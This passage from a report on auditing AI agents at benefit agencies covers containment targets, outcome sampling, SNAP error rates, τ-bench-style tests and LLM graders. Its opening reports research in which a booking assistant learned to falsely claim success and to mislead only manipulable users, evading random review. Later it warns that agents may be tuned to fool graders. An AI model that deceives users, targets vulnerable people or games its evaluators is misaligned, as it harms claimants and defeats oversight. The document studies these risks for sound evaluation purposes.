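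A 2025 machine-learning conference paper by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues describes a problem closer to the one on a benefit line. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed. The researchers also found that when only 2 percent of users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to recognise and mislead them while treating everyone else properly. A review of randomly chosen conversations could easily miss this behaviour.

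These users were simulated, and the researchers were looking for manipulation, so the results don't show how often it would happen in a real service. OpenAI's model was a general assistant, and its fault was flattering users rather than ending conversations. Both cases make it plausible that an AI agent trained to treat silence as success would learn to discourage people, but neither involved a benefit agency or a containment target.

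### When containment is worth having

Containment can be what the citizen wants. Someone who asks for her next payment date gains nothing from waiting for an employee to read it to her. The model's 90 percent threshold applied to a case where mistakes were serious and staff were reasonably easy to reach. The threshold is lower when mistakes are less serious or staff are harder to reach.

| Inquiry | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of a handoff | Accuracy needed |
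|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed decision, short queue | 200 | 70 | 90% |
| Payment date, short queue | 10 | 70 | 73% |
| Disputed decision, very long queue | 200 | 10 | 70% |

An AI agent that reads payment dates from the record should easily exceed 73 percent. The last row can help justify using an AI agent, but an agency could also make a mediocre one look worthwhile by letting its phone queue get worse.

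Containment also frees staff for difficult cases. Suppose 1,000 people call, 600 with simple requests and 400 with difficult cases, and staff have time for 500 calls. If staff take calls as they come, they will help with about 200 of the 400 difficult cases. If an AI agent correctly settles 550 of the simple requests, only 450 people need staff, and staff can help everyone with a difficult case. A containment rate of 55 percent would then reflect a very good service.

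If the agency then set a target of 70 percent, it could meet that target only by keeping at least 100 difficult cases away from staff, even if the AI agent settled every simple request. A target should therefore never exceed the share of inquiries that the AI agent can settle. That share varies, so a target that suits an ordinary month may be too high after a change in the law brings in more complicated questions.

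Containment is a fair measure for requests that the system can complete during the conversation, such as changing a phone number and reading the new one back from the record, if the agency reports those requests separately. Callers must also be able to reach staff without trying several times, or the rate will include people who wanted a person and couldn't get one. For general questions, the agency would need to publish the accuracy of the answers in contained conversations beside the rate. Containment shouldn't count as success for disputed decisions or stopped payments.

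### Telling a bad incentive from a bad motive

None of this proves that an agency or supplier has turned people away to improve its figures. The Social Security Administration made its service look better when it stopped publishing callback waits, but that isn't evidence that anyone made staff harder to reach.

People can also fail to get help for reasons other than a containment target. Missouri's interview line turned callers away because the state had too few people to answer it. A menu with no clear route to staff may simply be badly designed, and an AI agent may give wrong answers because nobody updated its source pages.

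Proof would require evidence of what people knew and did, such as a contract that ties a bonus to containment, followed by an instruction to offer callers a staff member less often. Timing could also help. If an agency introduced a bonus in July, after which handoffs fell and wrong answers rose while callers kept asking the same kinds of question, the bonus would be a likely cause. Even then, the supplier might have changed the settings without telling the agency.

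## How could resolution be measured by what the citizen received?

An agency can estimate how often its AI agent settles inquiries by checking a random sample of a few hundred. It can wait long enough for a decision or payment, then have people who know the rules find out what each citizen received. American states already audit food assistance similarly, although they sample payments and denials rather than inquiries.

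### Six steps

1. Group contacts into inquiries. Mrs Pruitt's two calls about her stopped payment make one inquiry. If the agency sampled calls, someone who rang four times would be four times as likely to enter the sample as someone who rang once.
2. Decide what counts as a correct outcome for each kind of inquiry before anyone sees the results.
3. Link the contacts to the benefit record. If a caller never proved who they were, a reviewer can ring the number back and ask what happened.
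4. Wait for the outcome, which takes longer for some kinds of inquiry than for others.
5. Draw a random sample of the inquiries that ended without staff, including those where the person hung up, and have reviewers mark each one.
6. Publish the share of correct outcomes beside the containment rate, with a margin of error.

For a benefit with monthly payments, the rules for the second and fourth steps might look like this:

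| Kind of inquiry | Correct outcome | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| General information | The answer was accurate and complete enough to act on | Immediately, against that day's guidance |
| Status of a claim | The answer matched the record | Immediately, against that day's record |
| Transaction | The record changed as requested and the next payment was right | A week after the next payment |
| Casework | The official applied the rules correctly and any money due arrived in time | After 90 days, and again when the case closes |

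A correct refusal counts as a resolution. If only approvals counted, the AI agent would score better by encouraging hopeless claims. An inquiry does not count as resolved if the person had to go to staff to correct the AI agent's mistake, even if the money eventually arrived.

Resolution is hardest to judge for people who hung up, and some of them won't answer when a reviewer calls. The agency shouldn't replace them with people who do answer, since people who are easy to reach may also have had an easier time with their claims. It can report the missing cases as unknown and show how much they could change the result.

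The timing of the reviewer's question also matters. The Taxpayer Advocate Service suggested that the IRS let callers take its satisfaction survey some time after the call. If a benefit agency waited a month to survey citizens, it could ask whether they had received their money.

### An audit of 400 inquiries

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent takes 50,000 inquiries in March, and 40,000 of them end without a transfer to staff. Of those 40,000, 30,000 are simple, such as payment dates and changes of address, and 10,000 concern eligibility. Reviewers randomly select 200 of each type.

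| | Contained inquiries | Correct in sample | Rate | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30,000 | 180 of 200 | 90% | 3,000 |
| Eligibility | 10,000 | 110 of 200 | 55% | 4,500 |

Adding the two samples together gives 290 out of 400, or 72.5 percent. That is too low, because eligibility questions make up half the sample but only a quarter of the inquiries. Weighting each rate by its share of inquiries corrects this:

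0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 55% = 81%

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another, is:

√(0.75² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200 + 0.25² × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 200) = 0.018

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 78 to 85 percent.

An agency that published only the overall rate of 81 percent would hide the 55 percent rate on eligibility questions, which account for a quarter of the inquiries but 60 percent of the failures.

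The interval for the eligibility rate is 48 to 62 percent. If the reviewers had sampled the two types of inquiry in proportion to their numbers, with 300 simple inquiries and 100 about eligibility, the interval for the overall rate would have been almost the same, but the eligibility interval would have widened to 45 to 65 percent. Even 200 eligibility inquiries are too few to detect small changes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 55 to 60 percent between two periods, the agency would need about 1,500 eligibility inquiries in each.

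Suppose reviewers couldn't trace the people behind 20 of the 90 eligibility inquiries marked as failures. If all 20 people had received what they were due, the rate would be 65 percent, so the agency should publish a range of 55 to 65 percent before allowing for chance.

The agency could then report, alongside the 80 percent containment rate, that the AI agent correctly settled about 65 percent of all the inquiries it took (32,500 of 50,000).

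### How states check food assistance payments

The federal government pays for SNAP benefits, but states decide who qualifies and how much they receive. To check those decisions, each state draws one random sample from the households that received benefits and another from its decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits.

*§ 275.11 Sampling*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a state with at least 60,000 households on SNAP to review 2,400 paid cases a year, or 1,020 if it agrees not to dispute the resulting error rate on the grounds that the sample was too small. For denials and terminations, the minimum in the busiest states is 800, or 680 with the same agreement. States may not replace a household in the sample with another.

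Under eCFR's *§ 275.12 Review of active cases*, besides reading the file of a paid case, the reviewer normally interviews someone from the household face to face, looks at their documents, and goes to sources such as banks or payroll records when the documents aren't enough. The reviewer then works out what the household should have received and compares it with what the state authorised.

States review about 50,000 cases a year, according to *SNAP Quality Control* from the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA). USDA reviews about half of them again and combines both sets of findings to calculate each state's payment error rate.

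The rate adds overpayments to underpayments instead of letting them cancel out. Suppose a state issues a total of $1,000 to three households. One gets $100 too much, one gets $60 too little, and the third gets the right amount. The error rate is 16 percent, although the state overspent by only 4 percent. Small errors don't count. The cut-off was $57 in fiscal 2025 and $58 in fiscal 2026, according to USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). If the second household had been $50 short, the rate would have been 10 percent.

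USDA (2026) reported in June that the national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion. Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points of this and underpayments 1.33, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026). The analysis was published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that wants the recent SNAP cuts reversed.

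The payment error rate measures errors in dollars, not the share of households that received a wrong payment. It isn't a fraud rate either, since most errors are honest mistakes by officials or households. An audit of an AI agent would do better to count people, because a few large errors could otherwise outweigh many small ones that matter a great deal to the families concerned.

Even an audit this thorough can produce unreliable data. USDA (2018) reported finding data quality problems in 2014 and suspending the error rates for fiscal 2015 and 2016 while it examined every state's system. States review their own decisions and face penalties for high error rates, so they have a reason to be lenient. An agency that audits its own AI agent would have a similar conflict of interest, so an outside body could recheck some of its cases.

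### Denials get a lighter review

When a state wrongly denies a family food assistance, it doesn't count as a payment error because no payment was made. USDA covers these cases with a separate measure, the case and procedural error rate. It was 43.81 percent in fiscal 2024, with state rates ranging from 7 percent in South Dakota to 82 percent in Georgia, according to USDA's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025).

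SNAP's case and procedural error rate covers unclear letters, late notices and skipped procedures as well as wrong decisions. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, treats it as the share of people whom states wrongly denied or cut off, but the true share is probably much lower. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports a rate of 44.5 percent for fiscal 2023, with the decision itself inaccurate in 17 percent of cases. A state with one badly worded standard letter could have a very high rate even if most of its decisions were correct.

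Still, wrong decisions in 17 percent of cases would be a serious problem, and the review probably misses others. Under eCFR's *§ 275.13 Review of negative cases*, the reviewer checks whether the case record supports the state's stated reason. The reviewer may contact the household if the record isn't enough to decide this, but doesn't have to establish whether the household was entitled to benefits. FRAC points out that if an applicant can't get through for an interview, the denial counts as proper because the record correctly shows no interview.

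Missouri's rate for fiscal 2024 was 22 percent, half the national figure. Yet that May, a federal judge ruled against the state over the phone line that kept applicants from their interviews. Missouri may have sent clearer letters than other states, but its low rate is weak evidence that people could get through by phone.

This kind of review can miss a large group of people. CBPP's *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* summarises Cook and colleagues' analysis of about ten years of records from one state, which denied 35 percent of new applications and 32 percent of renewals on procedural grounds. People without earnings lost benefits this way at renewal as often as others, although most were very likely still eligible. The review's sampling rules also leave out people who withdrew their application or whose benefits lapsed at the end of their term, so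 somebody who gave up may not appear in either sample.

The gap matters more now that money depends on one of the two measures. From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more must pay between 5 and 15 percent of their SNAP benefit costs. Wrongful denials carry no comparable penalty. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that some states are trying to reduce errors partly by demanding more documents. Arizona did this after laying off hundreds of eligibility workers, and its number of recipients fell by more than half in ten months. Congress also tightened the eligibility rules in that period, so the paperwork doesn't explain the whole fall.

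An agency that audited only the claims its AI agent helped to complete would create the same incentive. The sample has to include people who received nothing, and reviewers have to check whether they were entitled to something. Publishing the measures together also helps. For example, the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* covers payment accuracy, the case and procedural error rate, and the timeliness of decisions in one monthly document.

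### Testing on a copy of the database

An audit can begin only after citizens have used the AI agent. Before launch, developers can test it on invented customers and records, then check whether the records end up as they should.

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the AI agent can look up and change records. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes if the final database is identical to the one correct result and its replies contain the required information, which software checks by searching for specific text.

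A benefit agency could write a test in which a mother tells an AI agent that she has changed banks. To pass, the agent would have to check her identity, enter the new account on her claim and leave her other details alone. It would fail if it said "I've updated your bank details" without updating them.

The method has weak points. If the database should stay unchanged, an AI agent that does nothing also leaves it in the correct state. A search for "$412" would match both "your payment is $412" and "you will no longer get $412".

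Newer tests check more than earlier ones. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a test that also checks for side effects, such as a change to an unrelated customer's record during a refund. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) requires the agent to take the right actions in the right order, include the right content in its reply, and leave protected records unchanged. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that in part of τ²-bench, the simulated customer can also operate the system. This is closer to a benefit claim, where the claimant may have to upload a payslip before the claim can proceed.

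*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking test that may be the closest published one to benefit work. The AI agent has to find the relevant rules in about 700 linked documents and then make the right changes to the customer's account. Leading models passed only about 25 percent of the tasks on a single attempt, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026), and about 40 percent when the developers gave them the right documents. The models therefore had trouble applying the rules as well as finding them.

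Scores have since risen. The highest on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* leaderboard is 51.3 percent, for Qwen3.8 Max, though differences between versions of the test may account for some of the gain. Simple requests about a payment date would be far easier than these tasks. But on this evidence, an agency should be cautious about letting an AI agent apply complicated rules without staff involvement.

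A single attempt also hides inconsistency. Developers therefore report pass^k, the chance that an AI agent succeeds at the same task *k* times out of *k*. If it succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With three successes in four attempts, pass^1 is 75 percent, pass^2 is 3 ÷ 6 = 50 percent and pass^4 is zero. For a benefit agency, a low pass^k means two people in the same position could get different results.

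The simulated customers are probably τ-bench's biggest weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared people with 31 models that played the customer in τ-bench's tasks, and found that the models behaved differently from people. It also mentions that later audits found faults in some of the tasks and in the scoring. According to *CAST* (2026), an extension called τ-trait gives the simulated customers more varied personalities, which should help somewhat.

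A simulated customer has written instructions about what to ask for, but a real claimant may not know which facts matter, may have lost the letter with the claim number, or may have to hang up early. The test also ends with the conversation, so it misses cases where an official refuses the claim weeks later. A good score is a reason to try the AI agent on a small number of real inquiries and audit them.

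### Checking a model that marks the inquiries

Human reviewers can grade only a sample, but a language model could grade all 40,000 inquiries. The agency would have to give the model the benefit records as well as the transcripts, and find out how often it is wrong. *Counsel* (2026) presents a dataset for testing such graders on shop and coding tasks. A benefit agency would need its own test cases.

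Two reviewers should first mark the same cases without seeing each other's verdicts or the model's, and a third can settle any disagreements. If the two often disagree, the marking rules need revision before anyone compares the model's verdicts with the reviewers'.

Suppose the model then marks the 200 eligibility inquiries from the invented audit:

| | Model passes | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found a correct outcome (110) | 99 | 11 |
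| Reviewers found no correct outcome (90) | 36 | 54 |

The model agrees with the reviewers in 153 of 200 cases, or 77 percent, but it passes 40 percent of the failures. It rates 67.5 percent of the inquiries as having ended well, compared with the reviewers' 55 percent. Agreement would be even less informative for the simple inquiries, because a model that passed everything would agree with the reviewers 90 percent of the time.

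If the agency knows both error patterns, it can correct the model's figure:

true rate = (share the model passes − share of failures it passes) ÷ (share of successes it passes − share of failures it passes)

Here that gives (67.5 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 55 percent. If the model passes 72 percent of all eligibility inquiries the following quarter, the corrected estimate is 64 percent.

That estimate is less precise than it looks because the 40 percent comes from only 90 cases. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent, which would put the corrected rate between 70 and 55 percent. Although the model has marked about 30,000 cases in the quarter, this range is about as wide as the one reviewers would get by marking 200 by hand.

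The correction also assumes that the grader keeps making the same mistakes at the same rate. If developers tune the AI agent to score well with the grader, more of the agent's wrong answers will be the kind that the grader misses. The agency would therefore have to repeat the human check after every substantial change to the agent or the grader. The grader may be more useful for finding likely failures, so that staff can ring the people affected and put things right. The published rate would still come from the human sample.

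### A trial against staff

An audit can't show what difference the AI agent made. Some people would have received the right payment whatever the agent told them, and others would have done no better with staff. To measure the difference, an agency could randomly assign half of callers to start with the AI agent and half to join the queue for staff.

Callers assigned to the AI agent should still be able to ask for a person. Three months later, the agency would look up what each caller received and compare the groups as it first assigned them. Leaving out callers who switched to staff would remove many of the AI agent's failures from its results.

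The trial should measure both who receives the benefit and whether the amount is right. In these invented results, each group has 1,000 people:

| | AI agent first | Staff first |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the benefit | 500 | 600 |
| Receive the right amount | 475 | 552 |
| Right amount, as a share of those paid | 95% | 92% |
| Right amount, as a share of the whole group | 48% | 55% |

The AI agent's payments are more accurate, but this may be because people with complicated claims gave up, leaving mostly easy ones to pay. Dividing the number of people paid correctly by the number in the whole group avoids this problem. Reviewers would also need to check a sample of unpaid people in each group to see how many were not entitled to anything and how many had missed out.

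Detecting a five-percentage-point difference would take about 1,600 people in each group, and a two-point difference would take nearly 10,000. A large agency could enroll enough people for either, since the Los Angeles experiment with flexible interviews had 65,000 applicants.

Moving half the callers to an AI agent shortens the queue for the other half. The staff group would then get better service than if the AI agent didn't exist, so the trial would understate the AI agent's value. The agency could instead switch the AI agent on and off in randomly chosen weeks and compare everyone who rang in each kind of week, though the trial would have to run longer. In either design, people with a stopped payment or a deadline that week should go straight to staff.

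### Privacy, cost and delay

Linking conversations to payments gives the agency more information about people's lives, which could put them off asking. A woman who wants to know whether her payment would fall if her boyfriend moved in may hang up when asked for her claim number. The agency can let people ask general questions anonymously and check only the answer. For other inquiries, it can let only reviewers see the linked records, and only for cases in the sample.

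Reviewers may also find mistakes that would cost the citizen money to correct. In SNAP, states must correct any errors they find, so they pay households what they are owed and recover overpayments. If an agency applied the same rule to people it called about an AI agent, some would refuse to talk, probably including many with wrong payments. The agency would have to decide in advance whether to apply the rule, and tell people before they answer.

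The audit's cost is modest but not negligible. The Canada Revenue Agency spent about an hour on each call it assessed. If simple inquiries took an hour each and eligibility inquiries took four, reviewing the 400 inquiries in the invented audit would take 1,000 hours. At $50 an hour, each quarterly audit would cost $50,000. By comparison, an AI agent that contained 40,000 inquiries a month would cost about $119,000 a quarter at Intercom's price of 99 cents each. A small agency could audit once a year or share reviewers with other agencies.

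Outcomes are also known too late for day-to-day management. USDA won't finalise the SNAP error rates for fiscal 2026 until the end of June 2027, nine months after the year ends. An agency could watch repeat contacts for early warning and publish outcomes grouped by month of first contact. By June, for example, it might report that 70 percent of March's casework inquiries had ended correctly, 12 percent had ended wrongly and 18 percent were still open. Leaving out the open cases would raise the success rate to 85 percent and hide the people who had waited longest.

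Resolution is harder to measure when entitlement is contested, because reviewers may disagree with the official, and an appeal judge may disagree with both. SNAP reviews avoid some of these disputes by leaving out households that keep their benefits while they appeal. An audit of an AI agent could include such households as open cases and update the result after the appeal. For disability benefits, where the decision depends on medical judgement, reviewers may be able to check only whether the person got a decision on time and whether the official followed the proper steps.

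No sample of inquiries can include people who never make contact. An agency has to find them through other records, such as a list of families on Medicaid who don't receive SNAP, and ask some of them whether they knew about the benefit and what stopped them from applying. The results belong in a separate take-up figure, since an AI agent that only answers the phone could settle every inquiry correctly without reaching any of these families.
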